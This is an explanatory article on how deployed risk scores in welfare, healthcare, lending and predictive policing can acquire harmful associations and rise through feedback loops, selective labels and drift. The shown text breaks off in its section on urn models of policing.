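# AI risk scores that rise through their own use: harmful associations, feedback loops and drift in deployed learning systems

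## What is the concern, and how does a risk score learn from its own use?

A risk score is a number that a model assigns to a person, place or item to estimate the likelihood of a bad outcome, such as a loan default, a patient's death or a fraudulent benefit claim. A machine-learning program learns the model's rules from past cases, and the model then uses them to score new cases. Banks, hospitals, courts, police forces and welfare agencies use the scores to decide whom to lend to, whom to treat, where to patrol and whose papers to check.

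The effects of those decisions end up in the data used to build the next version of the model. As the computer scientist Hardt writes in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), "The model moves the data". The concern is that if a model has learned a false link between some trait and risk, acting on that link may produce records that seem to confirm it. The scores of people with that trait may then rise although nothing about those people has changed.

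### Once round the cycle

The cycle starts with data on past cases. Each case has features, the facts available beforehand (such as age, income, address and earlier claims), and a label, the recorded outcome the model learns from (such as "fraud found" or "loan repaid"). Training means searching for the rule that best predicts the labels from the features. The trained model then turns the features of a new case into a score. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the simplest way to turn that score into a decision, which is to set a threshold above which the agency, or the system itself, acts. The action leads to a new recorded outcome. The cycle repeats when the operator retrains the model on newer data, usually gathered while the earlier version was in use.

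A feedback loop is a chain like this, in which a model's output changes the data that it or its successor later learns from. Much depends on the labels, and often the only one available is a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters. Arrests, for example, stand in for crime. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points out that this proxy is flawed if police are much more likely to arrest members of some groups for certain crimes. Labels can also be selective, meaning that outcomes are recorded only for the cases on which somebody acted. A lender, for example, never finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

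Suppose a welfare agency has two groups of claimants, A and B, with 1,000 people in each. In both groups, 5% of claims are fraudulent. The agency checks 100 claims in A and 400 in B for a reason that predates the model, such as the office that handles group B having more inspectors. Inspectors pick claims at random within each group, and a check always catches fraud.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
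| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Claims checked | 100 | 400 |
| Fraud found | 5 | 20 |
| Fraud rate among checked claims | 5% | 5% |
| Fraud rate if unchecked claims count as honest | 0.5% | 2% |

The result depends on how the agency treats the 1,500 claims that nobody checked. If it leaves them out of the training data, the two groups correctly look the same. If it records them as honest, 45 undetected frauds in group A and 30 in group B are labelled as honest claims, and a model trained on those data will rate group B as four times riskier than group A.

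The agency can still make 500 checks. It now uses the model to check the highest scores first, so all 500 checks go to group B. They find 25 frauds there and none in group A, where nobody is checked any more. The recorded rates are now 2.5% for group B and 0% for group A. The next model will therefore give group B a higher score than the last one did, even though no claimant's behaviour has changed.

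Whether the error grows depends on how the agency allocates its checks. Had it divided its 500 checks in proportion to the scores, it would have sent 100 to A and 400 to B, found 5 and 20 frauds, and calculated the same rates as before, 0.5% and 2%. The error would have persisted through every retraining without growing. (Mathematicians study such cases with urns of coloured balls, in which each draw alters the odds of the next.) Leaving out the unchecked claims corrects the error here only because inspectors chose claims blindly. If they had picked suspicious-looking claims in one group but not the other, the rates among checked claims would also have been misleading. A more reliable remedy is a random audit group, a set of cases that the agency selects at random and checks whatever their score.

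Although the numbers are invented, the task is real. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. However, in a written answer (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, 2026), the department denied using any such model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation.

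### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who voice the concern usually treat three claims as one, but each needs its own proof. One is that the system learns a harmful association, meaning a link between a trait and risk that is false or results from past treatment, and that hurts people when somebody acts on it. The link between group B and fraud is an example. To show that it is false, an investigator needs outcomes that the agency's own choices did not shape, such as those of a random audit group.

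Another claim is that the system's own use raises the score. A rising score doesn't establish this, because fraud in group B might really have increased, in which case the higher score is correct. Researchers call any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use a distribution shift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) separates shifts with outside causes, such as the aging of a hospital's population, from shifts caused by the deployed model, such as when a system for sorting patients changes who arrives and when. Only a shift caused by the model supports the claim, and identifying one requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under a different model or no model.

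Whether a score injures people is separate from whether it rises. A score that never changes can still ruin people, and a rising score hurts no one if nobody looks at it. Baumann cites the Dutch system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud, which disproportionately targeted low-income families and minorities and led to wrongful accusations with devastating financial consequences. This is evidence of a harmful association and of injury, but it doesn't show whether the scores also rose through their own use.

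### What the decision changes

In the claimant example, the agency's decisions changed the training data but not the claimants. Decisions can also change the claimants themselves. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback loops and sorted the loops into five types, according to which part of the cycle the decision alters. The table applies these types to the welfare agency.

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | How it might arise at the welfare agency |
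|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up to be scored | Honest people in group B get tired of checks and stop claiming |
| Individual | The person | A stopped payment pushes an honest claimant into undeclared work |
| Feature | A recorded fact about the person | The file now contains an earlier investigation, which the model counts as a warning sign |
| Outcome | The outcome | A claimant under review misses a deadline that only people under review face, and the agency records a breach |
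| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | Only checked claims can enter the data as fraud |

These loops can easily occur together in lending. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score, a feature, even if the borrower is no better at handling money. A higher interest rate makes default, the outcome, more likely. Rejected applicants never enter the repayment data, and some will not apply again. Any of these loops may also be what Pagan and colleagues call adversarial, meaning that people react to the decision rule to get a better decision, for instance by opening several credit lines to appear creditworthy.

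The distinctions matter because the same rising score can be false in one loop and true in another. In the ML model loop, the extra fraud in group B exists only in the files, and a random audit would still find a rate of 5%. In an individual or outcome loop, the actual rate rises towards the score, so the audit would find more violations in group B than before. An investigator who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the model had been right from the start.

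A feedback loop can make things better or worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a content platform with 1,000 users in two groups and switched on one type of loop at a time. With a sampling loop, in which users who got no recommendation left and newcomers resembled those who stayed, the second group shrank from 504 users to 89. With a feature loop, the initial data were set to understate the second group's interest in the content, and this error faded as new clicks came in. These are toy settings, each designed to show one effect, so they show that both outcomes are possible but not how common either is in practice.

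### Loops that confirm a prediction and loops that defeat it

In a self-reinforcing loop, acting on a prediction makes it look more correct, whereas in a self-cancelling loop, acting on the prediction prevents the outcome and makes the prediction look wrong. Hardt's examples are online recommendations, which users click on because the model ranked them highly, and traffic forecasts, which send so many drivers down the recommended route that it jams. Fybish and Susnjak describe both kinds of loop in medicine. A forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw the treatment that was keeping the patient alive, and a forecast that a patient will return to hospital prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

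Self-cancelling loops are often safe for the people concerned, at least the first time round. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) discusses American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give those pupils extra help. If the help works, the pupils graduate and the prediction looks wrong. But a model retrained on those records, without a note of who received help, would rate similar pupils as likely to graduate, and the next cohort might get no help.

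Engineers call self-reinforcing loops positive feedback and self-cancelling loops negative feedback. Pagan and colleagues warn that these terms cause confusion, since some authors use "negative" for any loop with bad results, including loops an engineer would call positive. They also caution against equating reinforcement with escalation. A self-reinforcing loop can level off, for example because the quantity has a ceiling (the agency in the example can't make more than 500 checks), and a self-cancelling loop can overshoot and swing back and forth.

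### Continuous updating, periodic retraining and frozen models

How quickly this happens depends on how the operator updates the model. Some models adjust a little with each new outcome, while others stay fixed for months until the operator retrains them on all the data collected since. The slower schedule gives people time to check the data before the next version goes live. But *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by engineers at Google, points out that feedback loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when updates are infrequent.

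A frozen model, one that nobody retrains, can still give rising scores because its inputs keep changing. For example, such a model might add one point to a claimant's score for every earlier check. If the agency checks 10% of group A and 40% of group B each year, then after five years the average score will have risen by half a point in group A and two points in group B. The model itself has not changed, so the whole increase comes from the feature loop, in which past decisions become input data about the person.

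*Modeling Feedback Effects in Repeat Use Risk Assessments* stresses that people encounter high-impact scoring systems repeatedly over a lifetime, and that each assessment depends heavily on the past and strongly affects the future. Yet nearly all studies validating the risk tools used in criminal courts test them at a single point in time. Such a test can measure how well a tool ranks current defendants, but not how much the tool's earlier scores contributed to their records.

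### Where the concern comes from

The idea is much older than machine learning. Hardt traces it to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 work on economic forecasting, and the best-known statement of it is *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* by the sociologist Merton (1948). Merton describes an imaginary solvent bank whose depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money, and it fails. Merton was most interested in how the prophet can then cite what happened as proof of being right, which sustains what he called a "reign of error".

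Merton's serious example was race. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming that they broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and most jobs, many Black workers took the only work on offer, which was replacing strikers, and this seemed to confirm the claim. As evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted Black workers. In a footnote, he also described the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that defeats itself.

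Merton's prophecies come true. The bank really does fail, and a depositor can see that it has shut. In the claimant example, group B never becomes more dishonest, yet evidence for the false belief still accumulates because the agency knows about fraud only through its own checks.

Sculley and colleagues brought the problem to software engineers. They distinguished direct loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data, from hidden loops, in which two systems affect each other through the world. For example, if two investment firms each run a stock-market model, a bug in one can change the prices the other learns from. For direct loops, they suggested adding some randomness to the system's choices or shielding part of the data from the model's influence. The paper is a warning from practitioners and contains no measurement of a loop in operation.

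Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) introduced the concern to general readers. *Justice in the age of big data* (O'Neil, 2017), which is taken from the book, describes PredPol, a program that police in Reading, Pennsylvania, used to choose which small squares of the city to patrol. A year after buying it, the police chief announced that burglaries had fallen by 23%. O'Neil's objection concerned minor offences such as vagrancy or street drinking, many of which are recorded only if an officer is there to see them. If a department feeds these into the program, "the policing itself spawns new data, which justifies more policing".

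O'Neil bases her argument on how the data are generated and reports no measured rise in any score. Victims report burglaries whether or not a patrol is near, so if patrols deter burglars, the data will show fewer burglaries and the scores will fall. Street drinking, however, enters the data when a patrol passes, so more patrols can add records and raise the scores. The same software could therefore produce a self-cancelling loop for burglary and a self-reinforcing one for street drinking. She proposed excluding minor offences from the data.

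Mathematical study of the general case expanded in 2020 with the paper "Performative Prediction", which, according to Kehrenberg and colleagues, treated deploying a model as itself a cause of distribution shift. More recently, the concern has spread beyond scores for people and places. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes models whose output enters public text collections that developers use to train later models, so errors and biases could compound from one generation to the next.

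## How does a deployed model come to hold a harmful association?

A feedback loop usually starts from an error already in the model. In the claimant example, the false link between group B and fraud came from uneven checking and from counting unchecked claims as honest. Models in hospitals and banks pick up false links in other ways. Often they fit their data well, but the data measure something other than what their users care about.

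### Cost in place of illness

American health systems use commercial software to select patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores that one tool gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with the tool's inputs, its label and the patients' medical records. The hospital automatically referred anyone who scored above the 97th percentile to its programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

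The tool's maker had left race out of the inputs. The gap came from the label, a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Spending was used as a proxy for need because sicker people generally cost more, but Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, though their data can't separate these.

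An accurate model can still hold a harmful association. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 per condition on patients in one group and $1,600 in another. A model that forecasts spending perfectly will forecast $8,000 both for a patient with four conditions in the first group and for a patient with five in the second. Leaving group membership out of the inputs doesn't prevent this, because earlier bills and procedures can carry the same information.

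The real tool predicted its label, cost, well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". The harm here comes from scores that are too low, because patients then miss out on help. To estimate how many places were at stake, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

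The team then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% of scores were Black. When it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year, 26.7% were. Accuracy fell modestly, with the top group accounting for 16.5% of all spending under the cost model and 12.1% under the conditions model. The maker of the original tool repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found the same bias. With a label that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%. Because only the label changed, this is strong evidence that the label was responsible for the bias. The study didn't follow the tool through successive versions, so it can't show whether the gap was growing.

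### Deaths that treatment prevented

A model can also learn a misleading association when it predicts death itself rather than a proxy. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit them and treat the rest at home. One program in the project learned rules that people could read, including the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

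Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. The model had therefore estimated the risk of death for an asthmatic who receives the usual intensive care. A doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic home needs to know the risk without that care, which is much higher. Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals wouldn't expose the fault, because those hospitals had treated their asthmatics in the same way.

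The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC measures how well a model ranks bad outcomes above good ones; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The team still did not use the networks on patients, because if the rule-learning program had learned the asthma pattern, the networks must have learned it too, and they might have learned others that nobody could check for. No patient was sent home because of the pattern, so the case is a near miss.

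Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. They used a newer kind of model that shows the effect of each feature as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843, but asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but had not yet confirmed it. An expert can delete or redraw a misleading graph in such a model, but must first recognise that it is misleading. Any doctor would notice that the asthma rule was odd, but a smaller error in a less familiar feature could easily be mistaken for a real medical finding.

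Another graph from the same model showed lower risk for patients whose blood urea, a sign of kidney trouble, nobody had measured. Doctors presumably skip the test for patients who look well. If so, a missing result helps predict risk, but only while doctors keep ordering tests in the same way.

### Clues that work only in the training data

A model can learn a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. A recent example comes from cancer medicine, where laboratories test tumours for biomarkers, such as a mutation in the BRAF gene, to help choose a treatment. Several research groups have trained models to infer these biomarkers from microscope images, which would be faster and cheaper. Dawood, Branson and colleagues tested such models on samples from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer (*Confounding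 factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, 2026; patient count from The Pathologist, 2026).

BRAF mutations often occur in tumours that also have microsatellite instability, a result of faulty DNA repair. A model can therefore do well by recognising the instability and predicting the mutation from it. The researchers checked for this by testing the models within subgroups, such as only tumours with the instability, where its presence can't distinguish one case from another. Accuracy fell substantially, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026). For certain tasks, the models scored just over 80% overall, while predictions based only on the tumour's grade, which pathologists already assess by eye, scored around 75%.

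Subgroup tests are hard to interpret because patients within a subgroup resemble each other more, so almost any model will distinguish them less accurately. A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (2026) describes a model trained to detect artery disease on images made with a technique that combines light and sound. One scanner had taken more of the images of sick people, and another had taken more of the images of healthy people. The model performed well only when this link between scanner and disease was at least as strong in the test images as in the training images. Otherwise its AUC dropped sharply, whereas the AUC of a model trained without the link held steady. The first model also tended to find disease in images from one particular scanner, which in a clinic would mean false alarms for healthy people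 scanned on that machine.

Not every model relies on the shortcuts available in its data. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* (2025) describes a check on a model that detects heart attacks from heart tracings. The researchers tried to predict heart attacks from only the recording machine's location, software version and cart number, and got an AUC of 0.495, which is no better than guessing. This rules out those three features as shortcuts, but the check would have missed any shortcut the researchers didn't think to test.

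### Outcomes that nobody recorded

When labels are selective, the obvious remedy is to fill in the missing outcomes using similar cases whose outcomes are known. For instance, a lender could assume that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as accepted applicants with the same income, age and job.

This works only if the lender based its decisions solely on the facts in the file. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who overrule a favourable score because the applicant has a court judgment for debt, which the model's data don't include. The rejected applicants are then riskier than accepted applicants whose files look the same. If the staff had overruled the score out of prejudice, the rejected applicants might have been just as safe. The recorded outcomes would be identical in both cases, so they can't show whether the rejected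 applicants were riskier.

A little arithmetic shows how much this leaves open. Suppose 100 applicants look identical on paper. The lender accepts 60 of them, and 6 of those default. The default rate for the whole group is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × (default rate among the rejected).

The last quantity could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate lies somewhere between 6% and 46%. Collecting more data in the same way makes the 10% estimate more precise but doesn't narrow the range. *Hidden Tails* (2026) works out such ranges for the risk of extreme losses and calculates which missing outcomes would be most worth discovering.

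An analyst has to add assumptions to get a single answer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that, among people with the same recorded facts, the decision was unrelated to the outcome. This fails if a judge or loan officer noticed something informative that isn't in the data. The paper also assumes that people of every recorded type had some chance of being accepted, which isn't true when a model applies a strict threshold. In the set-up of *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the decision-maker sees an outcome only when the current model's score reaches the threshold. Any estimate for people below it is an extrapolation, because there are no observed outcomes for similar people.

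Courts face the same gap. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that bail tools predict whether a defendant, if released, will miss a court date or commit another crime. If a judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

Kozodoi and colleagues measured the damage in lending using a rare set of small loans that a lender had approved at random. They found that testing a model on previously accepted customers gives misleading results, usually making the model look better than it is, because an earlier model had selected those customers as the safest. Guessing whether rejected applicants would have repaid brought only modest improvements. Correcting the test was more useful, and profits rose by about 8% when the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy was used to decide how many applicants to accept.

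In medicine, missing outcomes can outnumber recorded ones. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients in hospital after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have recovered, because doctors withdrew or limited life support or because another fatal complication intervened. Developers have often counted such patients as bad outcomes. A model trained on those labels largely learns when doctors tend to stop treatment rather than how likely a patient is to wake up.

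For each of these patients, three to five experts had estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues compared several models against the known outcomes and the experts' estimates. Models that ranked the known cases about equally well gave substantially different probabilities for the unknown ones, and making a model agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known cases. The experts' estimates are informed guesses, so they can't show which model is right. But the comparison shows that a good score on the known cases puts almost no constraint on a model's predictions for the others, who include many of the patients whose families and doctors most need a forecast.

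### Changes in the world outside

A model can also start out sound and go wrong later because the world changes. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of distribution shift by what changes and what stays the same. Here x stands for the features of a case and y for its outcome.

- **Covariate shift** changes P(x), the mix of cases, while P(y | x), the probability of the outcome for a case with given features, stays the same. An example is a hospital that starts to see more infants.
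- **Label shift** changes P(y), how common the outcome is, while cases with that outcome look the same as before. In a bad flu season, more children might need a bed, but those who do would arrive with the same symptoms as in other years.
- **Concept shift** changes P(y | x) itself. If doctors begin to admit children whom they would previously have sent home, the same symptoms now imply a higher chance of admission.

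Covariate shift, a change in the mix of cases a model sees, does harm on its own mainly when the model is wrong about some kinds of case. Most models are, and the new mix may contain many cases of a kind that was rare in the training data.

Real changes tend to mix the three kinds of shift. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, analysed 409,307 emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia between July 2018 and June 2024. A classifier could tell visits after January 2022 from first-year visits with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, so the mix of cases had clearly changed. The share of children admitted rose from 19.7% in 2019 to 21.3% in 2023, which could reflect label shift, a different mix of patients or different habits among doctors. The link between admission and features such as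 urgency and main complaint had also changed, which is concept shift. The largest changes coincided with Western Australia's main wave of COVID-19 in early 2022.

### How much accuracy models lose

The Perth model was meant to forecast how many children would need a bed, using what a nurse records on arrival. The researchers ran it through old records in date order, as if it had been in use, and compared a version they never retrained with versions they retrained at intervals from a week to three years. Besides AUC, they measured the daily bed error, which is the gap between the forecast and the number of beds actually needed. The forecast is the sum of the children's admission probabilities, so three children with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 give a forecast of 1.2 beds.

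In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation at a general hospital in the same city. They trained a model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from the next six years.

| Hospital and period | Retraining | AUC | Daily bed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's, 2019 | Never | 0.852 | 2.7 |
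| Children's, 2024 | Never | 0.799 | 10.6 |
| Children's, 2019 | Weekly | 0.851 | 2.5 |
| Children's, 2024 | Weekly | 0.838 | 1.8 |
| General, average for 2018–2023 | Never | 0.875 | 7.4 |
| General, average for 2018–2023 | Every six months | 0.893 | 4.0 |
| General, average for 2018–2023 | Every three months | 0.892 | 4.5 |

An AUC of 0.852 means that the model gives a randomly chosen admitted child a higher score than a randomly chosen discharged child about 85% of the time. By 2024 this had fallen to about 80% for the unchanged model. Weekly retraining prevented roughly three quarters of the fall. The error in the bed forecast worsened much more. The children's hospital admits about 38 children from its emergency department on an average day, and by 2024 the unchanged model's forecast was off by more than a quarter of that number, mostly because it predicted too few admissions.

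At the general hospital, the unchanged model's average AUC in later years was higher than the 0.860 it had scored on the original data, but its bed forecasts became far worse. This can happen because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If everyone's risk rises by a fifth, the order stays the same but every forecast is too low. An agency that acts on a fixed threshold may therefore see a good AUC even though the threshold no longer corresponds to the same level of risk.

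Retraining more often wasn't always better. At the children's hospital, monthly retraining did about as well as weekly, and longer gaps made the bed forecasts worse. At the general hospital, Williams and colleagues found no difference between retraining every three months and every six. The retrained models' errors in forecasting beds also grew there over the years. One possible reason is that each retraining used all the earlier records, so a recent change had little effect among years of older data.

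*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reports a much higher figure, with performance degrading in 91% of cases. Each case pairs one of four standard types of model with one of 32 datasets, which makes 128 pairs. The datasets covered the weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 shares. The researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, they trained a model on a year of data, tested it on data from some later date, and divided the later error by the error at the start. They had chosen datasets without abrupt changes and models that performed well at first.

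The 91% counts pairs in which the error grew by any amount. Some models got worse slowly, others were accurate for a year and then failed suddenly, and in others the average error barely changed while individual errors became more erratic. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after about a year while a simple linear model stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that drift in the data alone can't explain the decline and that the choice of model also matters. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) caution in *High Time for Pathology AI* that the 91% figure is not an estimate of how many medical tools will degrade, and they treat degradation as a risk that may not materialise.

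A model can lose more accuracy when it is moved to a new place than over years of use in the old one. *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* (2025) reports that the accuracy of a model for finding the cause of brain haemorrhages fell from 0.79 on its developers' data to 0.65 on data from elsewhere. It also cites a review of models that diagnose from medical scans, in which 81% of the studies found worse performance on outside data.

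### Why operators retrain, and what retraining brings in

These results are a good argument for retraining, but the two Perth studies tested it under unusually favourable conditions. They replayed old records, so the model's forecasts could not affect whether a doctor admitted anyone. The model therefore caused none of the changes in the data and had no influence on the outcomes used to retrain it.

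A risk score in use rarely has that advantage. Vela and colleagues note that retraining requires constant access to recent, correct outcomes. A lender's recent outcomes come from people its model accepted, and a welfare agency's come from claims its model selected for checking. In a hospital, outcomes may reflect treatment that the score prompted. An operator who leaves the model alone risks the kind of decline seen in Perth, but retraining completes the feedback loop, because the new model learns from outcomes that the old model's decisions helped to produce.

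Retraining also does not remove errors that were there from the start. A model that predicts health spending will still predict spending after it is retrained on newer data, so it will keep underestimating the needs of patients on whom hospitals spend less. Yousef and colleagues recommend finding out why performance has dropped before deciding whether to retrain.

Retraining sometimes can't correct for the change that prompted it. For example, a lender's model may learn to reject applicants from a town where the main factory has closed and many people have defaulted on loans. If the factory reopens, the residents could repay again, which is a concept shift. A frozen model would keep rejecting them because it learned from the bad years. A model retrained every month would also keep rejecting them, because nobody in the town has received a loan since the rejections began, so the data include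 no repayments from the town after that point.

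## How can a score keep rising when nothing in the world has changed?

A risk score can keep rising round after round while the behaviour behind it stays the same, which is worse than merely staying stuck, as the lender's score for the factory town did. Researchers have studied this most closely in predictive policing, where a program uses crime records to suggest where officers should patrol, and the patrols then add to the records. Most of this work consists of simulations and proofs, in which the researchers set the true crime rate and can check the scores against it.

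### PredPol in a simulated Oakland

PredPol, the program that O'Neil criticised, divides a city into squares and gives each one a risk score. Its formula comes from research on earthquake aftershocks, as Mohler, Short and colleagues explain in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015). The score of square n at time t is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μₙ is the square's background rate, and the sum runs over the crimes already recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each crime adds θω to the score, which then fades at a rate set by ω. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary raises the expected number of crimes by 0.02 a day at first and by half as much a week later. In trials in Los Angeles, the program re-estimated its scores every morning from the previous 365 days of records. It then flagged the 20 highest-scoring squares, each 150 metres wide, in each police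 division.

The formula uses only recorded crimes, so it can't distinguish a square with more crime from one where the police record more of it. The statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac examined the consequences in *To predict and serve?* (2016), which the AI Incident Database reproduces in full. They needed a measure of drug use that didn't come from the police, so they built a synthetic population of Oakland, California, a list of invented residents who match the census in age, race, income and home location. They used a national health survey to estimate how likely a person with each profile was to have used illegal drugs in the past year. As Whitcher explains in *Quantifying Injustice*, a column for the American Mathematical Society, Lum and Isaac then randomly labelled each invented resident a user or non-user, using the probability for that resident's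 profile.

Estimated drug use was similar across the city, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in places outside them. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on the records for every day of 2011, it mostly flagged places that the records already over-represented. Policing based on those predictions would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, despite similar estimated drug use between the two groups.

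That run had no feedback, because the records stayed the same whatever the program flagged. Lum and Isaac therefore ran it again, adding 20% to the crimes observed in each flagged square and including the extra crimes in later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for flagged and unflagged squares grew wider than in the first run. Lum and Isaac concluded that predictive policing predicts future policing rather than future crime.

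The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how the algorithm responds to extra discoveries, but not whether real patrols would make them. The deployment was also hypothetical, since Oakland's police dropped their plan to buy PredPol in 2015, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. The article also reports that PredPol leaves out drug offences and arrest data. Sean Malinowski, a Los Angeles police officer who worked on its development, said that leaving out arrests was meant to prevent a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

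Lum answered such objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). She and her coauthor chose drug crime because surveys provide an independent measure of it, but the feedback result doesn't depend on those surveys being right. Even if the records were representative at first, they would become unrepresentative once police sent officers where the program predicted crime and recorded the extra crime they found.

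### An urn in place of a city

Lum and Isaac showed the effect in one program with one set of data. To find out why it happens, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. They represented the crime records as an urn, with a red ball for each incident recorded in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day goes as follows:

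1. The program draws a ball at random, and the officer patrols the area of that colour. If 60 of the 100 balls are black, B has a 60% chance of getting the patrol.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. The ball goes back into the urn. If the officer found a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes in too.

The share of black balls is B's risk score. The labels are selective, because an area without a patrol gets no new ball however much crime takes place there. The model's other assumptions are favorable to the police, since the officer has no prejudices and spots crime equally well in both areas.

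Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate, and that the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first crime is discovered in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next crime has a two-thirds chance of being discovered in A. After two discoveries, the urn holds three red balls and one black, two of each, or one red and three black, each with a probability of one third. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

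With other starting counts, the final share is a random draw from a Beta distribution. If the urn starts with r red balls and b black ones, the probability density of a final red share x is proportional to

x^(r−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1).

The crime rate doesn't appear in this formula, so the outcome depends only on the starting records and luck. Luck matters little when there are many balls at the start. The two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379, so the first would start with 61.6% of the balls. If their true crime rates were equal, it would have about a 95% chance of ending with a share within three percentage points of that.

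Scores don't rise on average in this case, but a false difference in the starting records persists, as it did in the welfare example when the agency divided its checks in proportion to the scores.

### A small difference that grows

The outcome changes if the areas differ even slightly. Suppose that a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If x is the current share of black balls, the probability that the next new ball is black is

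0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x)).

When x is 50%, this comes to 52.4%, which is B's share of the crime (11/21). The score should stay there, but when x is 52.4%, the formula gives 54.8%, and for every x between 0 and 1 it gives a result higher than x. B's score therefore keeps rising even though neither crime rate has changed, and Ensign and colleagues proved that it approaches 100% in the long run.

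The score keeps rising because the same advantage is counted twice. B gains balls because a patrol there is slightly more likely to find a crime, and again because patrols go there more often. This greatly exaggerates a real difference. If the starting records had wrongly favoured A, the same arithmetic would eventually have moved the patrols to B, past the correct share.

### Adding reports from residents

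Police also hear about crime from the public, whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues added these reports to the urn, assuming they match the true crime rate in each area. Every day, both areas contribute balls for reported crimes, and the patrolled area also contributes balls for crimes the patrol discovers.

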